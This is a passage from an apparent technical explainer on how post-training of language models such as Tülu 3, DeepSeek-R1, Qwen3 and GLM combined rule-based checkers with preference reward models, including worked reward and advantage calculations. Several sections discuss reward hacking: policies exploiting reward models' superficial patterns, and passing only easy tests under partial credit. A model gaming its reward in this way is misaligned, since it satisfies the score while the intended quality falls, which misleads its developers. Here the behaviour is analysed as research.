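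The checkers were the primary target by all three measures, because they supplied the task reward on every prompt and at every step of the reinforcement learning. Preference data had a smaller role in this stage. The team started PPO's value network from a reward model trained on preferences, which worked better than starting it from the fine-tuned policy. This reward model helped estimate the expected reward but did not contribute to the reward itself.

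The gains from this stage were modest, and they mostly appeared where the training had aimed:

| Benchmark | 8B after SFT | 8B after DPO | 8B after RLVR | 70B after DPO | 70B after RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
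| Average of all benchmarks | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO added 8.1 points on GSM8K, 10.5 on MATH and 8.3 on IFEval, and RLVR then added 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3. Preference pairs therefore account for most of the improvement after supervised fine-tuning, even on tasks that a program can mark. The comparison favors DPO, which came first and had easier gains available. Still, these results from November 2024 gave little reason to expect that checkers would soon dominate post-training.

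The 70-billion-parameter model gained nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5%, and less than a point on each of the other two target benchmarks. The average over all benchmarks barely moved at either size, and safety fell slightly. The test problems also closely resembled the training prompts, because the team trained on GSM8K's training set and tested on its test set, and the instruction constraints followed IFEval's categories. The gains show that RLVR could improve a chosen skill without much damage elsewhere, but they are weak evidence about reasoning in general.

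### Checker rewards with and without a reward model

The Tülu 3 team also tested whether adding a reward model's score to the checker's would help. It trained on GSM8K problems with the checker's score alone as the reward, and separately with the sum of that score and one from a general reward model trained on preferences.

The checker did better alone than with the reward model's scores added. The team attributed this to noise in those scores, which was most visible in the average over the whole set of benchmarks, and advised against adding them.

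The explanation is plausible. When rollouts all reach the right answer, their rewards differ only in the reward model's score, which may be higher because a response is clearer or only because it is longer. Adding the score can also narrow the gap between right and wrong answers. If the checker gives a right answer 10 points more than a wrong one, but the reward model gives the wrong answer 4 and the right one 1, the gap shrinks to 7.

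This is the most direct early test of the two sources, but it is narrow because grade-school arithmetic is where a checker is strongest and a preference score can add least. The team summed the two rewards, so the result doesn't rule out other combinations, such as using the reward model only to rank answers that pass the checker. The test also doesn't cover prompts without a checker. It supports leaving out the reward model when a reliable checker covers the task, as most RLVR setups have done. Lambert adds that models are hard to overoptimise in mathematics and coding, which is another reason to leave it out, although he notes that developers can still add a reward model's score with a chosen weight.

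A policy can still over-optimize a checker's reward. In the Tülu 3 experiments, lowering the KL penalty let the policy move further from its starting point, and its average benchmark score tended to fall even as it earned more reward. The checker was still as accurate on arithmetic as before, but it tests only one property of an answer, and a weak penalty does little to keep the others from getting worse.

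### Scaling up the recipe

Ai2 next applied the recipe to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. AIwire reported the launch at the end of January 2025 in *Ai2 Launches Tülu3-405B Model, Scales Reinforcement Learning for Open Source AI*. According to Ai2's *tulu 3 405B*, a main purpose was to test RLVR and the training infrastructure at large scale. RLVR improved the MATH score more at this size than at 8 or 70 billion parameters.

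The gains didn't grow steadily with model size, since the 70-billion-parameter model had gained less on MATH than the 8-billion-parameter model. The largest model may have gained more because a stronger model solves hard problems often enough for the checker to reward some of its answers. Ai2 compared its result with similar findings for DeepSeek-R1, which had come out earlier the same month and used checked rewards on a much larger scale. Later open models scaled the method up further, so the small early gains of November 2024 don't measure what RLVR can do.

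### What a checker needs

A checker for mathematics needs a known answer and a way to find the policy's answer in the text. If the reference is 0.5 and the policy writes "1/2", a program that compares characters will fail a correct solution. Developers can write a more flexible comparison, ask for the answer in a fixed format, or do both. A fixed format makes the program simpler, but the reward then depends partly on formatting. Early in training, a policy that solves the problem but omits the required box around the answer gets zero reward, just like one that can't solve it.

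For code, the checker runs the program against a set of tests. The developer has to decide how to reward a program that passes only some of them. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a program that passes nine tests out of ten gets a reward of 0. Lambert describes other setups that give credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. Partial credit helps when the problems are hard. Suppose four rollouts pass 0, 3, 3 and 6 tests out of ten. Under the all-or-nothing rule, all four get 0 and GRPO has no learning signal from the group. Proportional rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 give advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. However, with partial credit the policy may learn to pass only the easy tests.

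Checking whether an answer follows an exact instruction requires a function for each type of constraint, but no reference answer or tests. A program can count paragraphs or look for a forbidden word, but these checks don't measure the quality of the writing. If a prompt asks for three paragraphs about the French Revolution, three paragraphs of nonsense will pass the check.

Checkers of final answers have a similar weakness. They pass a solution that reaches the right result through two errors that cancel out, and they pass half of all blind guesses on true-or-false questions. Proofs are even harder to check, because the question usually states the result and only the argument matters. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but not one in ordinary prose.

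Checking answers with a program leaves out much of what people ask assistants to do, including most of the prompts that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. A request for advice, a summary or a story has no answer key, and no list of exact constraints captures what would make the response good. Other questions fall between these requests and mathematics problems because they have a definite answer that can be phrased in many ways. If someone asks why a ship sank, "it struck an iceberg" and "ice tore open the hull" may both be right, but a program that matches strings will struggle to accept both.

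### DeepSeek-V3 divides the work

DeepSeek had to cover all these groups in DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters released in December 2024. Its reinforcement learning used GRPO on prompts for coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two sources of reward. It calls the first a rule-based reward model, which is a checker in the sense used here, and the second a model-based reward model.

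DeepSeek checked answers with rules wherever possible because it considered rules more reliable and resistant to manipulation. For some mathematics problems, it required the final answer in a set format, such as a box, and compared that answer with the known one. For programming problems, it compiled the code and ran test cases.

A trained model handled the rest. Where a question had a known answer in free-form text, the model judged whether the policy's response matched it. This is close to what a checking program does, except that a language model makes the comparison because string matching can't. Where there was no definite answer, as in creative writing, the model was given only the question and the response and rated the response's quality, as a traditional reward model does.

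DeepSeek trained this reward model from fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3. Unusually, each example in the preference data contained both the final reward and the chain of thought (written reasoning) that led to it. The result was an early generative reward model, which is trained to reason in writing before it gives a score. An ordinary reward model gives only the score, so a superficial feature such as length can raise it without any stated justification. Reasoning in writing lets the model work through the answer first. DeepSeek reports that this reduces the risk of reward hacking on specific tasks, but doesn't give measurements of the reduction.

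For open-ended questions, DeepSeek-V3 also supplied feedback on its own answers. DeepSeek followed constitutional AI, an approach from the developer Anthropic in which a model judges answers by written principles, and took a vote among several of the model's judgments. It tested this ability on RewardBench, where a grader has to pick the better of two answers:

| Grader | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
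| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one judgment | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, six votes | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |

Voting raised the average by 2.6 points and reasoning by 4.9, the largest gain. It would have helped far more if the errors had been independent. A grader that is right 87% of the time on every question, with unrelated mistakes, would reach about 98% with six votes and ties broken at random. Much of the remaining error must come from questions that the model repeatedly misjudges in the same way, which more votes won't correct. When the policy and the grader are the same model, they may also prefer the same kind of flawed answer. The section "How judged rewards fail, and how much error training tolerates"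 covers how judges fail under training pressure.

The report says that self-feedback greatly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations, but it doesn't compare results with and without it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a comparison of chat answers judged by GPT-4 Turbo, while its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.5, scored 50.5. The two models also differ in size, pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

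The same caution applies to DeepSeek-V3's mathematics results, because much of its fine-tuning data for reasoning originated with an internal version of DeepSeek-R1. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V2.5, adding data of this kind raised accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, from 74.6% to 83.2% and made the average answer almost twice as long. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore have gained a good part of its reasoning ability by imitating a model trained by reinforcement learning, before its own reinforcement learning began.

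DeepSeek doesn't disclose how many prompts or steps used each source of reward, so DeepSeek-V3's main target is unclear. All of its post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours in the official training run, or less than 0.2%, not counting earlier research and experiments.

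## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 limits the reward model to a short final phase

In January 2025, a month after DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek released two more models built from the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3's post-training had taken about 5,000 GPU hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists about 147,000 for the two new models, more than two thirds of them for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experiment that used no reward model. The other model, DeepSeek-R1, was meant as a usable assistant, and its training used a reward model only near the end. A peer-reviewed version of the report, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Nature* that September.

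### R1-Zero: checkers alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from the base model, skipping supervised fine-tuning. It suspected that human-written solutions would limit the ways of reasoning that the policy could discover. A short template told the policy to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and nothing else constrained what it wrote. The reward was

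reward = accuracy + format

Checkers for mathematics and code supplied the accuracy reward, as with DeepSeek-V3. The format reward encouraged the policy to keep its reasoning inside the tags, and the two rewards had equal weight. If each is worth one point, a wrong answer with the tags gets the same reward as a right answer without them. Once every rollout uses the tags, they all receive the same format reward, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the mean reward.

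At each step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts, the same batch size as InstructGPT's. InstructGPT trained on 500 such batches and R1-Zero on 10,400. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy. The penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement, so the policy could drift far from the base model over the whole run.

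Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. On the easier levels of MATH, accuracy soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to about 90%. The answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not favour length, and words such as "wait", "verify" and "wrong" became five to seven times as common.

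Not all of this came from extra training steps. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The use of "wait" surged at about the same point. DeepSeek presents that surge as a sign of the policy's own development, but the longer limit may have caused much of it.

### DeepSeek's case against neural reward models

DeepSeek says it kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning. It also says that retraining the reward models in response takes computing power and complicates the training pipeline.

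*DeepSeek-R1* applies the same argument to models that score each step of a solution, which had worked better than a single final score in *DeepSeekMath* a year earlier. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. Automatic labels were unreliable, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. The paper also says that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", citing Gao and colleagues. But it found step scorers useful for ranking finished answers, and it cautions that the methods it lists as failed attempts might still produce good reasoning models.

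### R1's stages

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it scored 46.6% on IFEval, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational first person, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The motive was mainly the user's experience, so human preferences shaped R1 from the start, through the examples. (DeepSeek warns that the friendly style may also win more trust than the model deserves.)

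DeepSeek next ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, using checkers and a new reward for staying in one language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency deteriorated without this reward and held steady with it. With the reward, mathematics scores hardly changed and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. A program can score language consistency by counting words, so DeepSeek could reward this human preference without a reward model.

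For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled many answers from the second-stage model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. Where rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to compare it with a reference. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, partly from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, and then fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set. The final model therefore did not keep the second stage's parameter updates and learned from that stage only by imitating its answers.

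The last stage was 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. The first 1,300 used only reasoning prompts, and the final 400 added general prompts and reward models.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | After second RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
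| IFEval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Codeforces is a site for programming contests. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a GPT-4 model to compare chat answers.

### The reward in the last stage

For a batch of mixed prompts, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward as a sum of three terms:

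reward = reasoning + general + language

reasoning = accuracy + format

general = reward model's score + format

language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

The reasoning term covers mathematics, coding and logic prompts. The general term covers prompts such as creative writing, editing, role-play and factual questions, along with prompts that test safety. Each rollout apparently gets one of these two terms, depending on its prompt. The language term applies to both kinds of prompt.

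In the Tülu 3 test, adding a reward model's score to the checker's verdict on the same answer had failed. R1 instead uses the reward model and the checker on different prompts. Because GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, a high helpfulness score can't make up for a wrong math answer. On a creative-writing prompt, however, the reward model's score determines nearly the whole update, because most rollouts will have the right format and language.

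### The two reward models it kept

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3. All the prompts were non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled to cancel any bias towards the first or second answer. DeepSeek averaged the judgments and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

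The helpfulness model is an ordinary reward model built on R1's architecture, so it is presumably about as large as R1. It scores only the final summary R1 writes for the user, so the policy can reason in whatever way earns the checker's reward.

The safety model evaluated the reasoning as well as the summary, because harmful content could appear in either. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It classified each response separately, so its scores had a meaningful threshold between safe and unsafe, unlike those of a Bradley–Terry model. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the corresponding model scored the responses to it.

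### How much of R1's training the reward models decided

Preference rewards were active in 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, or 24%. Their share of all R1's reinforcement learning is smaller, but DeepSeek doesn't give the length of the first reinforcement learning stage, so the share here is a rough estimate from training time. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took about 198 hours, and R1 trained for about 80 hours on the same number of GPUs. At the same pace, R1 would have trained for around 4,200 steps, with preference rewards active in about a tenth of them. The estimate would change if R1's answers were shorter or if some of the 80 hours went to fine-tuning.

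The prompt counts seem to point the other way. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning prompts and 66,000 general ones, so the reward models' share looks close to half. But if the last stage kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions, its final 400 steps had room for only 12,800 prompts. Even if every one had been a general prompt, that would be 24% of the prompts in the stage, and most of the 66,000 would have gone unused. (The list is also hard to reconcile with R1-Zero, which at 32 questions per step would need about 208,000 prompts for the 1.6 passes over the data that DeepSeek reports.)

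The formula does not weight its terms separately, and weights matter little when different sources score different prompts. Checkers were R1's primary target on the two measures that can distinguish between the sources.

Although the reward models were used only briefly, they probably account for much of the last stage's gain on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. During that stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while AIME rose by 1.7. The earlier reinforcement learning stage, which used only checkers, had raised AlpacaEval by 5.7 points and lowered ArenaHard by 3.8. These benchmarks may overstate the reward models' effect, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using ArenaHard's own judging prompt, which made the training target close to the test. Human votes are more convincing evidence. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1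 and a Google model, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

R1 did less well on safety. In DeepSeek's own test, run without the external filter DeepSeek uses on its service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When the questions included jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. A longer phase with the safety model might have helped, but DeepSeek didn't test this, and the two models differ in many other ways.

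### Does one hacked reward model condemn the rest?

DeepSeek limited the phase to 400 steps because it had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. As evidence, it plots training with the helpfulness reward model, where the reward rises while performance on Codeforces falls.

The plot shows that the reward was a poor guide to the policy's overall quality, but not why. The helpfulness model was trained on non-reasoning questions and was never meant to grade programs, so a policy might lose some programming skill while training on conversation even if the reward model judged conversation perfectly. Scores outside the rewarded tasks can also fall without a reward model, as Tülu 3's safety scores did while it trained on checkers alone. To establish hacking in the strict sense, DeepSeek would need to show that people liked the general answers less as their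 scores rose, and the plot contains no human ratings.

Hacking is still a likely explanation, since the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues predict it for a long enough run. But those curves also predict that hacking starts later with a better or regularly retrained reward model. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on about a twentieth as many comparisons as Meta had gathered for Llama 2, used one language model to label them all, and describes no retraining during R1's last stage. Its result concerns one reward model in one setting, and other reward models could fail sooner, later or in another way.

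DeepSeek used its reward models for roughly as long as its predecessors had, but did more checked training around them. At 512 rollouts per step, the 400 steps covered about 205,000 rollouts, although the checkers scored some of them. InstructGPT's entire run had covered 256,000, and Llama 2's PPO runs were no longer than that.

DeepSeek did not reject all learned graders. It found that a language model comparing an answer with a known reference was also robust against reward hacking, at least when the answer is short and well defined. So having a definite reference may matter more than whether the grader is a neural network. DeepSeek also hoped for a robust reward model for tasks such as writing, and it later used judge models for open-ended tasks in V3.2 and V4.

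The timing of the preference phase is also untested. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose updated version covers R1, argues that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. This is a reasonable reading of the recipe, but DeepSeek reports no run in which the preference phase came first.

### Why other developers followed

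Developers had reason to replace reward models for mathematics and code even without proof that every reward model fails, because automatic checkers were cheaper and kept working for thousands of steps. R1-Zero was still improving late in a run about 20 times as long as InstructGPT's, and its checker, unlike a reward model, needed no new labels during the run.

DeepSeek found similar gains on other models. About 10,000 training steps on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised AIME accuracy to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it predated OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, so it could not have learned from o1's output. In DeepSeek's early attempts with a different 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, answers grew longer and more repetitive, but AIME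 accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Checked rewards can only reinforce solutions that the policy sometimes finds, so results depend heavily on the starting model.

The finished model was also competitive with o1, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 against o1's 79.2%. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the result. Renting the GPUs for both R1 models would have cost about $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, more than any other open-weight model there.

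Teams with smaller models had an option that took even less compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on its 800,000 examples, and the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size scored only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Many developers could therefore benefit from checked rewards by fine-tuning on the answers of a model that had already trained on them.

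In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, Emma Jordan, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, says that human preferences are an imperfect use of reward-based training because they are subjective. Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty.

Checkers also had limits in R1's training. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics prompts. Tests for software engineering tasks ran so slowly that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on those tasks, and R1 scored only 7.2 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. For writing and other tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and called longer training on such tasks an open problem.

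## 2025–2026: How preference scores were combined with checked rewards

DeepSeek combined checkers with reward models for only 400 steps of R1's training, but the combination remained in use after R1. In Interconnects' 2026 *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Ai2 researcher Finbarr Timbers tells Lambert that nearly all leading developers dropped DPO after R1 and put preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning instead. He names Olmo 3 as the exception. Lambert adds that developers still use reward models, though no longer as the main target.

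A developer who uses both a reward model and a checker has to combine their scores into one update. Some ways of combining them reinforce wrong answers.

### Routing, weighting and gating

Routing gives each prompt a single source of reward. A mathematics problem goes to the checker and a request for a poem goes to the reward model, which is roughly how R1's reward sum worked. The two sources don't need a common scale, since they never score the same prompt. But the reward model has no influence on mathematics answers, so a clear solution and a muddled one earn the same reward if both reach the right result.

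Weighting adds the preference score and the checked reward for the same rollout, usually after multiplying one of them by a coefficient. Gating counts the preference score only if the rollout passes the checker.

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics problem four times. The first two answers are right and the last two are wrong, but the reward model likes the third answer best:

| Rollout | Checker | Reward model | Raw sum | Rescaled, weight 0.3 | Gated |
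| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.075 | 0 |

The raw sum ranks a wrong answer highest and a right answer lowest. The reward model's scores span 8 points while the checker's span only 1, so the checker has little effect. GRPO would turn these sums into advantages of −1.10, +0.37, +1.46 and −0.73, and the update would discourage that right answer more than either wrong one.

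The weighted totals use reward-model scores rescaled by subtracting the lowest score in the group and dividing by the range, which turns 2, 6, 10 and 4 into 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.25. Multiplying these by 0.3 and adding the checker's result puts both right answers ahead. With this rescaling, any weight below 1 keeps every right answer above every wrong one. Without it, the weight would have to be below 1/8 for this group, and the limit would change with each group's range.

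Gating gives the right answers the same totals as weighting does, but sets the totals of the wrong answers to zero. The advantages are +0.86, +1.13, −1.00 and −1.00, compared with +0.81, +1.14, −0.73 and −1.23 under weighting. Gating therefore discourages both wrong answers equally, while weighting is more lenient on the one with the higher preference score.

The two methods differ more when all four answers are wrong. Weighting then leaves only the preference scores, which GRPO scales into advantages of −1.18, +0.17, +1.52 and −0.51. This strongly pushes the policy towards the wrong answer with the highest preference score. Gating sets all four rewards to zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If all four answers are right, both methods rank them by preference score, which is usually what the developer wants.

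However, gating relies more heavily on the checker. If the checker rejects a correct answer because of its format, that answer also loses all credit for being clear or helpful. Gating also can't be used on prompts that have no checker.

### Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1

Most recipes published in early 2025 send some prompts to rule-based checks and others to a reward model. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, uses rules where an answer can be verified and a reward model where it is uncertain. The rules cover diagnosis as well as mathematics and code, because Baichuan takes known diagnoses from medical textbooks and case histories. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* had described a similar division two months earlier.

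Alibaba used a finer division for Qwen3, released in spring 2025. The largest models went through four stages of post-training, two of them reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the first reinforcement learning stage used 3,995 reasoning problems, each paired with a verifier. Over 170 training steps, the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

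The last stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria, and drew on three sources of reward:

- Rules scored tasks such as following exact instructions and using the right format.
- A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared answers with a reference where a strict match might reject a correct answer.
- A reward model trained on human preference data gave answers a single score without needing a reference.

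The preference signal therefore applies mainly to open-ended prompts, and Alibaba says it is meant to make the model more engaging and helpful. The description of this stage doesn't include any weights, the number of steps or the share of prompts for each source. It also doesn't specify whether a task could use more than one source at once.

Qwen3 is harder to classify than R1. Its reasoning stage, which used checked rewards, ran for only 170 steps, but Alibaba used large batches and many rollouts per problem, so those steps may represent a lot of training. Without similar figures for the general stage, outsiders can't tell which source of reward accounted for most of Qwen3's reinforcement learning.

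In a later recipe, Alibaba continued preference alignment without this kind of reward model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that also takes images, still lists helpfulness and style among the goals of general reinforcement learning, but the rewards it describes come from rules and from judge models that compare answers with a reference.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, trained its reasoning model M1 using generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before grading. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) uses them for problems that a program can't verify, including question answering and creative writing. When problems are divided this way, the reward models' influence depends less on any weight given to their scores than on how many such prompts there are and how often they appear in training.

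### GLM-4.5 and GLM-5

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has combined several sources of reward on the same prompts. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a general reinforcement learning stage that uses rules, human feedback and model feedback, and consists of several kinds of training.

Z.ai's broadest kind of reinforcement learning used about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories. Annotators compared answers for qualities such as safety, factual correctness and instruction following, and Z.ai trained a reward model on their choices. A language model also graded answers against written criteria, with different criteria for prompts that had a known answer. Z.ai combined the two scores because it considered the result more reliable than either alone, but its description doesn't include a formula or weights, so it is unclear how much the preference score contributed to the reward.

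For instruction following, Z.ai wrote prompts covering 151 types of constraint and scored the answers with rules, a trained reward model and a critique model. In a run on this task alone, the score on a separate test of instruction following rose along with the reward, and Z.ai saw no clear evidence of reward hacking up to about 1,000 steps. DeepSeek had stopped at 400 steps because it feared reward hacking. Z.ai credits its mixture of scoring methods, which is plausible because an answer that exploits the reward model may still fail a rule. But Z.ai shows a training curve only for the mixture, so the result could also be due to a good reward model or an easier task. Z.ai also doesn't report how it weighted the three scores.

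Preferences apparently played no role in scoring function calls, the structured requests a model makes to use outside tools. For individual calls, a rollout earned 1 if the format was right and the name, parameters and every field matched the reference, and 0 otherwise. For longer tasks, it had to use the correct format and complete the task.

Z.ai also trained separately against rare faults, such as mixing languages or repeating text, which often affected less than 1% of outputs. General training is an inefficient way to remove them. With a fault rate of 1% and groups of 16 answers, only about 15% of groups would contain a faulty answer, and a penalty of any weight would have no effect on the rest. Z.ai therefore collected prompts likely to trigger the faults.

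*GLM-5* (2026) explains more clearly why Z.ai mixes reward sources. Rules are precise but apply only to what a program can express. Outcome reward models, which score the finished answer, produce steady scores efficiently, but a policy can exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Averaging a steady grader with a less exploitable one could reduce both problems, although Z.ai's account of the general stage includes no experiment comparing the combinations.

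The general stage aimed for basic correctness, emotional intelligence, and task-specific quality. Z.ai calls correctness a prerequisite for the other two, since a polished answer with factual errors can mislead the user. Its report doesn't specify whether Z.ai enforced this by cancelling the rest of the reward when an answer contained a factual error. Z.ai also doesn't give weights or say which prompts each grader scored. It doesn't mention human preference data when describing the outcome reward models, so the size of the preference component is uncertain too.

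Z.ai also used answers written by human experts as examples of good style when training GLM-5. It had found that training only on model-written answers led to verbose and formulaic text.

### Why the missing weights matter

To estimate a preference component's influence, an outsider would need to know its weight, its spread within a typical group, and the proportion of prompts on which it counts. In the four-rollout example, the checker dominates the group because its results have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.11 for the preference scores after rescaling and weighting.

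The effect of the weight also depends on the training algorithm. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the weighted totals give advantages of +0.37, +0.52, −0.33 and −0.56 for the mixed group, but only −0.13, +0.02, +0.17 and −0.06 if all four answers are wrong. The preference score's influence is then closer to what a weight of 0.3 suggests.

The developers' reports don't give the weights or the spreads for Qwen3's general stage or for the merged scores in GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. The reports show that preferences remained part of the reward, but readers can't calculate from them how much the preferences changed the finished models.

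### Putting the scores on a common scale

DeepMind trained its dialogue model Sparrow with a reward that added a preference score to an average score for obeying rules, then subtracted penalties for length and bad formatting (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). Because the two scores had different ranges, DeepMind normalised each with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them.

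A running average, unlike the within-group rescaling in the example above, doesn't stretch small differences between scores to fill the full range. If the reward model gives four answers scores of 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0, rescaling within the group turns them into 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, even though the differences may be noise. Dividing by a running standard deviation of 3 instead would leave the scores at most 0.07 apart.

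Some later work adds the scores. In *AutoRule* (2025), a judge model checks whether an answer satisfies each rule in a list, and the reward is the fraction of rules satisfied plus a reward model's score, minus the KL penalty. The formula has no coefficient to weight the first two terms, and the fraction can't exceed 1, so a reward model whose scores vary by several points would outweigh the fraction.

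A fixed function can also limit the reward model's range. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, trained small models to lay out apartment buildings, a task in which some requirements are checkable and others are matters of professional taste. Programs checked whether the rooms fitted inside the building without overlapping and filled its footprint, and whether the plan had suitable corridors and living units. Practising architects supplied about 90,000 pairwise preferences for a reward model. The total reward was

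R = λ · tanh(s / α) + the weighted checked rewards

where s is the reward model's score and λ is its weight. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how quickly it levels off.

Without this step, the reward model's scores outweighed the checked rewards. Results were similar for α between 1 and 4, but checked rewards were lower at α = 10, probably because dividing scores by a larger α flattens high scores less. With α = 1, scores of 2 and 10 become 0.96 and 1.00, so the policy gains almost nothing from the higher score. With α = 10, they become 0.20 and 0.76. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues chose α = 3, which gives 0.58 and 1.00.

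They also tested whether adding the preference score improved the floor plans, using a model that reads images to compare plans from policies trained with and without it. This judge agreed with the architects' preferences on 77.5% of 10,000 pairs, so it is a useful but imperfect substitute for them. Adding the score made the plans worse for the smallest policy, which had 410 million parameters. The benefit grew with policy size and was largest for a policy based on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as its policy, and larger reward models predicted the architects' choices more accurately, so the larger benefit may come from the better reward model, the more capable policy, or both.

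This result differs from Tülu 3's, where adding a reward model to the checker on arithmetic problems made the model worse. A floor plan can pass every check and still be awkward to live in, so the preference score adds information that the checks lack. Limiting the score's range probably helped too.

### Using the reward model on answers that fail

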